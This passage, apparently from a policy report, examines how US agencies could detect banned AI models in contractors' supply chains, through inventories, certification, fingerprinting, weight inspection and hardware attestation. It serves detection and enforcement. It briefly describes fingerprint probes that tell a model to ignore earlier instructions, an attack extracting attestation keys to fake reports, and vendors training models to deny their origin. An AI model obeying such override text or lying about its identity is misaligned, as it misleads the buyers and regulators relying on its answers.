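The vendor's version leaves blank most of what the ban depends on. It is still useful because it names the host, which the agency did not know before, and someone can now ask the host the same questions. CycloneDX also has a separate `services` list for online services, where the vendor can name the host as `provider` and give the web address it sends text to.

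Even the host's complete entry could mislead a buyer that checks only the maker against a list of banned companies. The host retrained the model, so it can reasonably list itself as the maker and DeepSeek only as the parent, and Summary Pro would then pass the check. Software that reads these inventories would have to follow the parent field back to the original model, through several generations if necessary.

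An inventory can also go out of date. The host could put a different model behind the name Summary Pro next month without telling the vendor, and the vendor's entry would not change.

### How a signed digest works

The last row of the table guards against one kind of error by using a digest, a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Anyone who runs the calculation on an identical file gets the same code, and changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file that matches a given digest.

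A signature ties the digest to a person or company. Large models come as many files, so the publisher computes a digest for each file and signs the list of digests with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the list. A host that downloads the model checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the list. If they match, the host has the files that the publisher signed. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a free tool for signing and checking AI models this way.

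Digests are good at detecting files that have only been renamed, because they are calculated from a file's contents, not its name. If a host had downloaded R1 and relabelled it Summary Pro, the files would still match R1's published digests. A government could circulate the digests of restricted open-weight models, and any willing host could search its disks for matching files in an afternoon.

This search fails if the model has been retrained, compressed or even saved with the same weights in another format, because the altered file gets a new digest that doesn't resemble the old one. The signature on that file shows only that the host vouches for it and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The signature is just as valid if the host leaves the parent field blank or fills it in falsely. The vendor can't check the digest either, because it sends text to the host and never holds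 the model.

### Proposals in Congress

The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere want inventories of this kind. The House Homeland Security Committee groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials. Another would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

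These proposals belong together because a contractor could hardly comply with the ban without knowing its models' origins. A provenance standard could also make the parent field compulsory and define what counts as a parent. SPDX and CycloneDX leave both decisions to whoever fills in the form. Under a strict definition, the entry for a version of Meta's Llama retrained on R1's answers would list both Llama and R1 as parents.

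An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would require contractors to give the Defense Department a machine-readable AI bill of materials within 48 hours of a request, with details of the software, data and hardware behind the system. To meet that deadline, a contractor would have to collect its suppliers' inventories in advance and keep them current, which is probably the purpose of the deadline.

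### The requests to certify non-use of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon's order against Anthropic tested certification on a large scale. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises defence contractors, describes confusion in the requests sent by mid-July.

Agencies, and even offices within the same agency, sent requests that differed in deadline, scope and wording. Some were forms with two boxes, where the contractor ticked whether it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic products in a covered contract. At least one form was so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably have ticked either. Others were long questionnaires about the contractor's own use of Anthropic products, any Anthropic technology in what it delivered, its plans to adopt such products later and how quickly it could remove them. Many ended with a certification of accuracy that cited the False Statements Act.

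Prime contractors made matters worse by writing their own versions of what the government had sent them. Some required a subcontractor either to certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic products, after a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its lower-tier vendors, or to admit using them and attach a plan for complete removal by a fixed date. The FAR expressly does not require an audit, so these primes were demanding much more than the regulation required. Some requests went to companies whose contracts did not contain the relevant clause. A firm that supplied several primes could receive several incompatible forms in a week.

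The audit option would be nearly impossible for the software subcontractor in the vehicle-records chain, because it has no right to inspect the summarising vendor, let alone the host. If it signed anyway, it could make a false statement in good faith. It could instead follow Mayer Brown's advice to certify only what it has verified. The firm suggests a tailored reply that identifies the contracts covered, what the company reviewed and any assumptions it made.

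That advice is sound for the subcontractor, but its effect on the agency is mixed. A reply such as "we use no Anthropic products on this contract, and we do not know which model our summarising vendor runs" is more useful than an unqualified no because the agency then knows where to ask next. But if a thousand contractors each reply with their own scope and assumptions, the agency cannot combine the answers, and may not even be able to tell which contractors checked below tier one.

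Mayer Brown's note covers the first months of enforcement and describes the forms its lawyers saw. It does not show how many contractors found Claude because of these requests, or how many signed without checking for it. Its evidence suggests that the trial went badly, though mostly because of how the forms were drafted.

Defenders of certification can fairly reply that common wording would fix much of this. The FAR already has a single representation that every bidder makes in the same words. Below the prime contractor, however, the regulation requires only "the substance" of the clause, so each company can write its own version. The government could publish one form and require contractors to pass it on unaltered, so that a vendor with twenty customers could fill it in once and send each of them a copy. Companies that trace conflict minerals already share a standard questionnaire.

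A good form would also make it easy for signers to say they don't know. For each model, they could give the maker, the parent model and the company that runs it, and say whether they know this from their own files, from a supplier's written statement, or not at all. A subcontractor could answer every line truthfully without auditing anyone, and the agency could sort thousands of replies by how strong the evidence for them is.

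Better drafting helps less when the problem is bargaining power or honesty. A large host may ignore a small vendor's questionnaire, however clear it is. A vendor that has already trained its model to deny its origin will readily give false answers on a standard form.

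## The case for testing suppliers' systems from outside

If a vendor lies on a form about which model it uses, its customers can still study the replies that model writes. In the vehicle-records chain, the software subcontractor at tier two can therefore test a model running at tier four by sending questions through the summarising vendor's service. It can do this with the access it already pays for, without an audit right, further help from the vendor, or the host's name.

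The CISPA auditors tested resellers by fingerprinting their models. Fingerprinting can also identify related models, and it can use a model's parameters as well as its answers. It can provide evidence against a false certification even if no employee who knows the truth speaks up. It may also change a contractor's legal position, because a "reasonable inquiry" covers information in the contractor's possession, which would include a test result pointing to DeepSeek. A contractor that certified compliance despite such a result would find it hard to claim ignorance.

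Asking a model what it is would be the simplest test, but an unreliable one. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models ten times each and got the exact model name in only 20 of the 250 replies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, all ten times. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) explains that this usually happens because developers train their models on text from other companies' models, most often OpenAI's. So a vendor could ask in good faith and wrongly conclude that it had bought an American model.

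Fingerprinting relies on a model's unintended habits. Training leaves a model with thousands of them, such as how it words a refusal or which wrong answer it gives to a hard exam question. Developers use different data and methods, so these habits differ between models, and many survive later retraining.

### Three questions about an unknown model

Suppose again that the host's Summary Pro is a retrained DeepSeek R1. A tester could ask three questions about it.

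| Question | What the tester needs | Likely result for Summary Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model the supplier claims? | A trusted copy of the claimed model | If the host claimed it was Meta's Llama, a mismatch, with no sign of what it really is |
| Which of a list of known models is this? | Recorded answers from every model on the list | R1, as the closest relative on the list, or "none of these" |
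| Does this model descend from a restricted one? | The restricted model | Yes, from R1 |

Enforcing a ban mostly requires the lineage test in the last row. A tester can check a supplier's claim only if the supplier names a model, and a vendor that advertises a "proprietary summarising engine" hasn't named one. Identification works only for models on the tester's list, and anyone can retrain R1 to create a model that is on nobody's list. A lineage test needs only the restricted parent models, which are few, however many descendants they have.

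Claude is an exception because Anthropic does not release its weights. A supplier that conceals Claude is therefore normally using the unmodified model with its own instructions added, and comparing the supplier's system with a list of known models should be enough to identify it.

Tests also differ in the access they need. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A tester with black-box access sees only the finished text. Grey-box access adds the probability the model gave to each word fragment, which some commercial services report. White-box access includes the model's weights. An ordinary customer usually has only black-box access, and most of the methods below need no more from the supplier.

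### Checking a claim with model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares text from a supplier's system with text from a trusted copy of the claimed model. The tester sends both the same prompts and collects several replies from each. For the trusted copy, the tester can run the model itself if it is open-weight, or use the developer's own service if it is closed.

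Models choose their words partly at random, so even two copies of one model will give different replies. The test therefore measures whether replies from different systems differ more than replies from the same system. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two replies from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two replies from the supplier, and k is a score for how similar two replies to the same prompt are. E is the average over all such pairs. If both systems run the same model, the three averages should be equal and the MMD should be zero. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple k that counts the positions at which two replies have the same word fragment.

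This invented example uses whole words to show the arithmetic. The prompt asks for a four-word note on brake pads, and each system answers twice.

| Trusted copy | Supplier's system |
|---|---|
| pads worn, replace soon | pads worn, order new |
| pads worn, replace now | pads thin, order new |

The trusted copy's two replies match each other at three positions, and so do the supplier's. The four pairs that take one reply from each system match at two, one, two and one positions, an average of 1.5. The MMD is therefore 3 + 3 − (2 × 1.5) = 3.

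To judge whether 3 is large, the tester can sort the four replies into two pairs at random. There are three possible splits. The real one gives 3, and the other two give −1.5. (An estimate from a few replies can be negative.) A random split would match the real value one time in three, so four replies are too few to show a difference. Gao and colleagues collected about ten replies to each of 25 prompts and declared a difference only if chance would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time.

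With that many replies, the test detected every swap between 13 models except some within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time. Among smaller changes, it detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) 77.4% of the time in a typical case, and it usually detected light retraining on 1,000 examples. The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

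For a buyer enforcing a ban, those eleven results would justify little more than a question to the supplier, because a host that compresses Llama to save money will fail the test without breaking any ban. A pass is more useful. If the supplier names an unrestricted model and the system's replies match that model's, the buyer has good evidence that the supplier told the truth. This is a reason for contracts to require suppliers to name their models.

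Equality tests can also work with fewer replies from the supplier. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that uses one reply per prompt from the supplier and typically 100 from the tester's own copy. The tester ranks the supplier's reply among the copy's replies by the probability the copy assigns to each. If both systems run the same model, these ranks should be spread evenly across prompts.

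### Identifying a model from a list

LLMmap uses an approach from network security, where the tool Nmap identifies a computer's operating system from its responses to odd messages. Pasquini and colleagues wrote roughly 50 candidate questions, some with ChatGPT's help, then searched for a small set that worked well together and settled on eight.

Some of the candidate questions are about the model itself, such as when its training data ends or "Who created you?" Even a false answer helps, because a model tends to repeat the same falsehood. Others are harmful requests, since models word their refusals differently, or mild ethical questions, such as whether racism is wrong. Some are malformed, for example switching between French, English and Spanish mid-sentence. Some questions also include an instruction to ignore whatever came before, which weakens the effect of a vendor's hidden instructions.

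A small neural network then identifies the model from the eight questions and answers. To train it, the team ran each of 42 models under 75 set-ups that varied the hidden instructions, the randomness of the replies and whether the model could consult documents. On set-ups it had not been trained on, the network identified the right model 95.3% of the time. With only three questions, it was right about 90% of the time.

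A second version of LLMmap can add a new model to its list without retraining the network, and it correctly identified models added this way about 81% of the time. The classifier did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with Smaug, a retrained version of the same model. That mistake would matter to someone who needed the exact version, but the result would still be a clue for someone looking for descendants of Llama.

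LLMmap's 42 models are now old, but Yan and colleagues tested 25 models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their method, CAPTA, uses multiple-choice questions with no right answer. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20 trials and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20.

Small changes to a question can make it much more revealing. Four models all chose the lion as the most iconic symbol of Africa. Asked simply to choose one African animal, they split:

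| Model | Giraffe | Elephant | Zebra | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The options a question offers also affect how well it separates models. All four models chose the same playing piece for a board game until the team removed it from the list, and then each chose a different one. CAPTA automates this process. It starts with questions for which different models suggest different answers, then has another language model remove options round by round and keep the changes that separate the models better.

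CAPTA identifies an unknown system by comparing the system's answers with each known model's record. It adds one to every count so that an option a model has never chosen does not get a probability of zero. The animal question had six options, so on the figures above, the probability of answering "lion" is 21/26 (about 81%) for Kimi, 4/26 for Gemini and 1/26 for Claude. A single answer of "lion" is about five times as likely from Kimi as from Gemini, and 21 times as likely as from Claude. CAPTA combines these probabilities across all its questions and picks the model with the highest total.

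With ten questions, CAPTA named the right model 99.0% of the time on average. It scored 100% on all three Claude models with only five questions, which would help anyone enforcing the Pentagon's order. DeepSeek's models were harder to identify: V4-Flash scored 64.8% with five questions and 98.5% with ten, and V4-Pro reached 94.2% with ten. When the researchers removed five of the 25 models from the list, CAPTA correctly identified them as not on the list about 90% of the time, while still naming about 95% of the listed models correctly. At the highest prices among the tested models, answering 10 to 30 questions would cost between 5 and 14 cents.

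However, a summarising service may refuse a question about giraffes, or summarise it instead of answering. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore uses another language model to write questions that fit the service's subject. For example, a tester could ask the vehicle-records system to weigh the findings in an invented inspection report. AdaptPrint puts the same question to each candidate model and compares the answers. It also has the candidates continue the service's reply and answer follow-up questions about it.

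With 27 candidate models and 18 sets of hidden instructions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and in its top three 90.3% of the time. These results are well below CAPTA's 99.0%, but the task is closer to what a suspicious customer of a specialised service would face. A shortlist of three may also be enough for the customer to know what to ask the vendor.

### Testing for descent from a restricted model

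Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, because good students give the same right answers without copying. Scholars similarly use inherited variations in old manuscripts to work out which copy came from which, and they call the resulting family tree a stemma. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

To build a fingerprint of R1, a tester would start with 3,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions. R1 would answer each one four times, with the options rotated so that each appears once under every letter. The tester would keep a question only if it met four conditions:

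- R1 gets the question wrong.
- R1 chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations, so the choice does not depend on the letter.
- On average, R1 gives that option at least as high a probability as the best alternative. Choices with a wide margin are less likely to change when someone retrains the model.
- An unrelated model chooses that option in fewer than half of the rotations, so the mistake is not one that everybody makes.

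Stemma ranks the surviving questions, favouring wide margins and mistakes that the unrelated model rarely makes, and keeps the best 40. The tester then sends these to the suspect system in all four rotations and computes an alignment score:

A(S, T) = (1 / KC) × Σ 1[T's answer = S's recorded answer]

S is the restricted model and T is the suspect. K is the number of questions and C is the number of rotations, so KC is 40 × 4 = 160. The bracket is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all 160 replies. A suspect that repeats R1's mistake in 120 replies scores 0.75.

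The choice of questions strongly affects how well the test separates descendants from unrelated models. The team compared a direct descendant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with an unrelated Qwen model. On 40 random questions, the descendant matched the original's answers on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. On 40 questions selected by Stemma, the descendant matched on 39 and the unrelated model on only 10, about what guessing would produce.

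Zhang, Safronov and Martin then tested 56 public models in seven family groups. The groups included models that other people had retrained, merged, compressed or trained on a stronger model's answers. For each method, the team set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated pairs. A second experiment used 14 of the models and varied how a vendor might deploy them, changing the hidden instructions, document access and randomness settings.

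| Experiment | Pairs of models | Related pairs | Related pairs Stemma detected | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered models | 770 | 98 | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| Different deployments | 1,260 | 168 | 93.5% | 22.6% |

Formatting explains part of the gap between Stemma and the other methods. Chat services wrap a customer's text in extra markers before the model reads it, which disrupted the older methods. When every model in the first experiment received plain text, Stemma detected 89.8% of related pairs and the best alternative detected 81.6%. But an outside tester cannot control how a vendor wraps its text, so Stemma's tolerance for formatting is an advantage.

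These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether Stemma would find retrained DeepSeek models. The tested models had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, and none of the seven groups started from a DeepSeek model. The suspect model also has to answer exam questions. If a summarising service condenses the questions instead, Stemma counts every reply as a mismatch and gives a meaningless low score. A buyer could avoid this by requiring vendors to provide a plain question-and-answer connection to the same model.

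Building a fingerprint also requires the restricted model's probabilities for each option. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model such as R1 by running it, but not for Claude, so a tester would need a method such as CAPTA to detect Claude.

The Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers are harder to detect. The ban clearly covers them, but Zhang, Safronov and Martin grouped models by the weights they started from, not by the model whose answers they were trained on. By that standard these are Llama models, so a test for descent from R1 might miss them. Because DeepSeek published the weights, a tester could build a separate fingerprint for each model, but Meta's own Llama would probably make many of the same mistakes.

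Lineage testing would at least be quick and easy to share. In the team's experiments, building a Stemma fingerprint took about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect model took 38 seconds. A government laboratory could build a fingerprint for each restricted open-weight model and let every contractor use it. The team warns against accusing anyone on the basis of a score alone, and recommends reading it alongside licences and development records. In a procurement dispute, a high score would be a reason to demand those records.

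Other lineage tests use different habits. Hu and colleagues pick two words at random and adjust the end of a prompt until the original model slightly favours one of them as its next word. A descendant tends to favour the same word, so a set of these prompts serves as a fingerprint. In their experiments on five base models and about 700 altered versions, this method detected most descendants with almost no false alarms. But when the Stemma team ran it on their 770 pairs, it detected only 7.1% of the related ones. The two teams used different models and prompt formats, so a buyer should want results on systems like its suppliers' before trusting any single figure.

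### Several ancestors at once

A test that identifies only one parent can mislead when a model has several. If the host had merged R1 with a Llama model, a test that reported only the closest match might identify Llama, and the host would appear not to have used R1.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, instead produce a list of probable ancestors. They send many prompts to the suspect model and to a pool of candidates, and measure how often each candidate's replies differ from the suspect's. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it to the list. They repeat the test on the remaining candidates until none is closer than chance would explain.

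If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error, the procedure's list is mathematically guaranteed to contain every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time, given enough prompts. In an experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 names on average, so it included few unrelated models. The candidates and suspects came from 455 public models, none with more than 3 billion parameters.

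The guarantee concerns whether the list misses an ancestor, which suits an agency deciding where to look next. A supplier facing an accusation would care more about whether the list can include an unrelated model. The guarantee also covers only models in the pool, so a tester looking for banned models would have to include all of them in the pool.

### Identifying a model from an agent's actions

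Some suppliers use a language model as an agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a calendar or a code editor. The customer may then see only what the agent did and have no text to analyse.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's choices among equivalent tools also form a fingerprint. The test gives the model a simple task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending a message. It runs each of 20 tasks 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools each time, and records how often the model picks each tool. It then adds up the squared differences between these frequencies and a trusted copy's, and uses a permutation test to check whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

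AgentProv told apart all 630 possible pairs of 36 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it never judged a model to be different from itself. It was equally accurate on nine closed OpenAI models. A vendor's hidden instructions also affect it much less than they affect text-based tests, because a change in wording seldom changes which tool a model picks.

AgentProv tests whether a system runs the same model as a claimed one, but its measurements also contain hints about which model a system's model was derived from. Models in the same family usually made similar tool choices. Models trained on R1's answers resembled one another even when they started from different base models, so tool choices may help identify the retrained Llamas that a test of shared mistakes could miss. However, the evidence is mixed, because three Hermes models that went through the same retraining stayed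 closer to the models they started from than to one another.

An AI agent's actions could also reveal uses that testing the delivered product cannot, such as an engineer using Claude to write code. The agent may have to log in to a code repository or test server that the prime contractor controls while it works, and the contractor could examine its behaviour there.

CAPTA was designed to let a service identify the model behind a visiting agent. The service presents its questions as a routine verification step, like the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Yan and colleagues tested this on four popular agent programs, running each with seven different models. None of the agents refused to answer. CAPTA identified the model correctly 94.1% of the time from 10 answers and 99.7% from 30.

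In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers to identify the agents behind cyberattacks. One decoy hands over credentials only after the agent writes a short record of the change it wants to make. They identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using the wording of that record and any model name the agent declared. They also describe an earlier system, Trace, which recognised the model family from an agent's typed commands in 98% of sessions, though with only seven models to choose from.

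A prime contractor could adapt the methods from these studies to check compliance with a contract without asking its subcontractors for anything, although none of the studies used them for that purpose. The methods would work only if the agent itself connects to the contractor's systems, so they would not detect a model if an engineer pasted in its finished code by hand.

### Inspecting the weights

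An auditor can get much stronger evidence if the host lets them examine the model file. A digest of the file can identify only unaltered copies, but the auditor can check for altered ones by looking at how the model represents text internally.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) identifies a model by how it responds internally to requests it should refuse. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The auditor runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the numbers for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The auditor then combines the results from the middle layers into a single list, called a refusal vector, and compares two models' vectors on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

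Compressed copies scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against their originals, and merged models between about 0.67 and 0.79. Models trained independently by different developers scored close to zero. This wide gap let the method match all 76 altered models in the main test to the right family. Two older methods that also use the weights, HuRef and REEF, were just as accurate on a smaller set of 48, so access to the weights probably matters more than the technique. A Llama model with many of its weights deleted scored only about 0.3 against other Llama descendants.

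Only the host, or a vendor that loads its own model, can grant this access, so the agency would need a flow-down clause to obtain it. A host that did not want to show its file could compute the vector itself and send only the result, but the agency would then be relying on the host's word again. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic proof that a vector came from a particular set of weights, which would let a host keep the weights secret, but the proposal is still theoretical.

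## The case for technical proof of which model ran

Certification depends on what a supplier knows and is willing to admit, and fingerprinting identifies a model by its behavior. Technical proof uses evidence from the inference host's machines, where the model file is stored. When these machines generate an output, they also produce evidence of which weights they used, which a customer can check without trusting the host. Computer scientists call this goal computational integrity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes it as assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input.

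This evidence doesn't rely on the summarising vendor's word, so it works equally well whether the vendor doesn't know which model it uses, hasn't checked, or is lying. Unlike an inventory, it stays current, because each new proof reflects the model running at the time. The host can often produce it without revealing its weights, which removes an honest host's best reason to refuse.

The biggest advantage of technical proof is that a buyer can work from a list of approved models. A host can get past a list of restricted digests by retraining R1, which changes its digest. If the buyer accepts only approved digests, the retrained model is rejected, and nobody needs to recognise models derived from R1. However, someone has to approve every legitimate file, including each compressed copy of Llama.

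### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's operator. On modern servers it is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system running in memory that the processor encrypts with keys the host's staff cannot obtain. Intel calls its version TDX. Recent NVIDIA chips extend the protection to GPUs, the processors that run the model, and encrypt the links between them.

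*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sketches how a host could use such a machine to show which weights it has loaded. Suppose the summarising vendor has ordered a Llama model from the host.

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine containing an open-source inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests.
2. As the machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the software in its memory. Engineers call this digest a measurement. The GPU produces a signed report on its own firmware and settings.
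3. The server reads the weights from disk and computes their digest.
4. The vendor sends a nonce, a random number used only once.
5. The server hands the processor the weight digest and the nonce. The processor puts them in a report beside the measurement and signs the report with a key tied to that chip.
6. The vendor checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches the published server, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the weight digest is on the approved list.

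In symbols, the report is Sign(m, H(n, H(W))), where m is the measurement of the server, n is the nonce, W is the weights and H computes a digest.

The processor measures only the server program, which then measures the model's weights. The vendor can rely on the weight digest only because it can read the server's code, build the program itself and confirm that its build has the measurement given in the report.

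Here is how those checks would treat five hosts, four of them dishonest:

| What the host does | What the vendor finds |
|---|---|
| Loads the approved Llama | Everything matches |
| Loads a retrained R1 | The weight digest is not on the approved list |
| Loads the retrained R1 and edits the server to report Llama's digest | The measurement does not match the published server |
| Runs R1 but sends a report saved from an earlier Llama session | The nonce is wrong |
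| Loads Llama in the confidential machine while R1 writes the replies on another | Everything matches |

The last host passes because the report describes the machine, not the reply the vendor cares about. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses this in a design for public agencies that score grant proposals with a language model. For each evaluation, the confidential machine signs a record that links digests of the input, the measurement of the model and its scoring rules, the time and the output. If the host signed every summary this way, with a key that never leaves the confidential machine, a summary that R1 wrote elsewhere would have no valid record.

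Bicakci stresses that attestation cannot show that the model made a good decision. This is a serious limit for a grant applicant, but it matters much less for a ban that depends on who made the model.

Confidential computing now slows inference only slightly, at least on well-configured machines. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without the protection on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Inference lost about 1–3% of its speed with good settings and 30–40% with unmodified serving software. Training lost 10–13%.

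The slowdown comes almost entirely from communication. Each instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. Encryption also reduces the speed at which GPUs exchange results by roughly a tenth, which is harder to fix.

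A summarising service is a difficult case because it reads a lot and writes little, so the work of reading is spread over less output. In the closest tests, with inputs of about 32,000 tokens and replies of 256, one model lost 14.5% and another lost 1.9%. The first model was split across GPUs in a way that makes them exchange far more data. The host in the example might therefore lose anywhere between 1.9% and 14.5%, depending on how it splits its model across GPUs.

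Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and the supporting result they cite comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites losses on NVIDIA's older H100 of 2.9% when the chip handles 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handles one.

Security is a bigger worry than speed. Imamura describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap the wires between a processor and its memory and extract the keys that sign attestation reports. A host with such a key could sign a report naming any model. This matters here because the party under suspicion operates the machine in its own building, while attestation usually assumes that the operator cannot defeat the chip.

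Imamura's remedy is to house the machines that carry out audits with a neutral cloud company whose data centres are hard for outsiders to enter. A buyer could demand the same for inference by accepting reports only from machines rented in such a data centre. That would exclude small hosts that run their own racks. Another limit, according to Song, is that attestation built on confidential GPUs does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

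### Certifying a fact about secret weights

For an open-weight model, the agency can build its own approved list. It can download Llama from Meta, compute the digest and record it. If the host runs a private model that its own engineers trained, the digest in the report won't match any the agency has recorded, and the agency has to trust someone else to tell it which model that digest identifies.

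Property-based attestation certifies a fact about the software instead of its identity. Computer scientists proposed it in the early 2000s, and Imamura extends it to secret artefacts, including model weights. Before deployment, the host loads its secret weights into a confidential machine that runs an open-source audit program. The program computes the weights' digest, performs the audit and has the chip sign a certificate containing the digest, the audit settings and the result. When the host serves the model, the attestation report contains the same digest, and the customer checks it against the certificate. Nobody outside the host sees the weights, and the same certificate works for every customer.

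A buyer would want certification that the weights do not descend from a restricted model. The audit program would therefore need to run a lineage test, with the advantage over an outside tester that it could examine the weights directly. Xu and Sheng's refusal vectors would suit this well. The certificate would still carry the test's errors, since a model altered enough to evade a lineage test on an auditor's own computer would also evade it inside a confidential machine.

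A host could also run the audit under many settings and show customers only the best result. Imamura recommends that customers specify the settings they require. For a ban, that would mean fixing the list of restricted models, the test and the threshold in advance.

No published system appears to do this yet. Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script inside SGX, an older Intel environment, and did not audit a model. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It describes a working system on Intel TDX and an H100 that certifies how a language model was retrained, compressed or evaluated, or which model took part in a chat session. The system added less than 11% to the time of common operations. The properties defined in the paper do not include absence from a restricted list.

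Their retraining certificates could, however, help show which model Summary Pro was built from. Each one can record that a file with one digest was made by retraining a file with another digest on a particular dataset. A host that made every change inside such a machine could show an unbroken chain from Meta's Llama to Summary Pro. This would avoid the statistical errors of a lineage test, but only for models whose makers had kept certificates from the start. A reviewer would also need to check the training data, because a Llama retrained on R1's answers would have an equally unbroken chain.

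*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses cryptography instead of a trusted chip to produce similar evidence. In the lighter of its two setups, proving one training step took about 17 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take roughly two days.

### Replaying the computation

A customer that has its own copy of the promised model can rerun a request and compare the results. Because a model's choice of words is partly random, *DiFR* has the host and the checker use the same seed, a number from which a computer generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers.

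At each step, a model gives every possible next word fragment a score. Common serving software adds a random number to each score, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the fragment with the highest total. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the checker should get the same totals and make the same choice. An invented example, with the temperature at 1 and whole words for simplicity:

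| Next word | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| worn | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| thin | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| cracked | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The checker's copy picks "worn". The method, Token-DiFR, scores the host's word by how far its total falls below the winner's:

δ = (total of the checker's word) − (total of the host's word)

δ is 0 if the host also wrote "worn", 0.2 if it wrote "thin", and 1.4 if it wrote "cracked". The checker caps very large values, averages δ over many words, and tests whether the average is higher than an honest host would produce.

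Even honest hosts can show some mismatch, because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. In an earlier experiment that *DiFR* cites, a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and gave 80 different replies. Still, when honest hosts and the checker shared a seed, more than 98% of word fragments matched exactly. The checker first collects replies from machines it trusts to learn how much mismatch to tolerate.

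The team tested the method on three models with between 8 billion and about 30 billion parameters. It detected compression to four bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens (word fragments), or about two paragraphs. AUC measures how well a test separates honest from dishonest cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The team counted only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, pooling honest results from different GPUs made a small change in temperature too hard to distinguish from rounding.

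These changes all affected how a host runs the right model. The team did not swap in a different model, but R1 should disagree with Llama far more often than a compressed Llama does, so a few summaries would probably be enough to expose the swap.

The checker needs a good deal to do this:

- the full weights of the promised model, and chips that can run them
- the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions
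- the reply, the seed and the sampling settings
- a set of replies from trusted machines, to calibrate the test

Checking a reply takes less computing power than producing it. The checker can feed the finished text through the model in one pass, processing three to five times as many tokens per second as the model can when writing a reply. The checker can also test only a random sample of replies, since a host that uses the wrong model will usually do so consistently.

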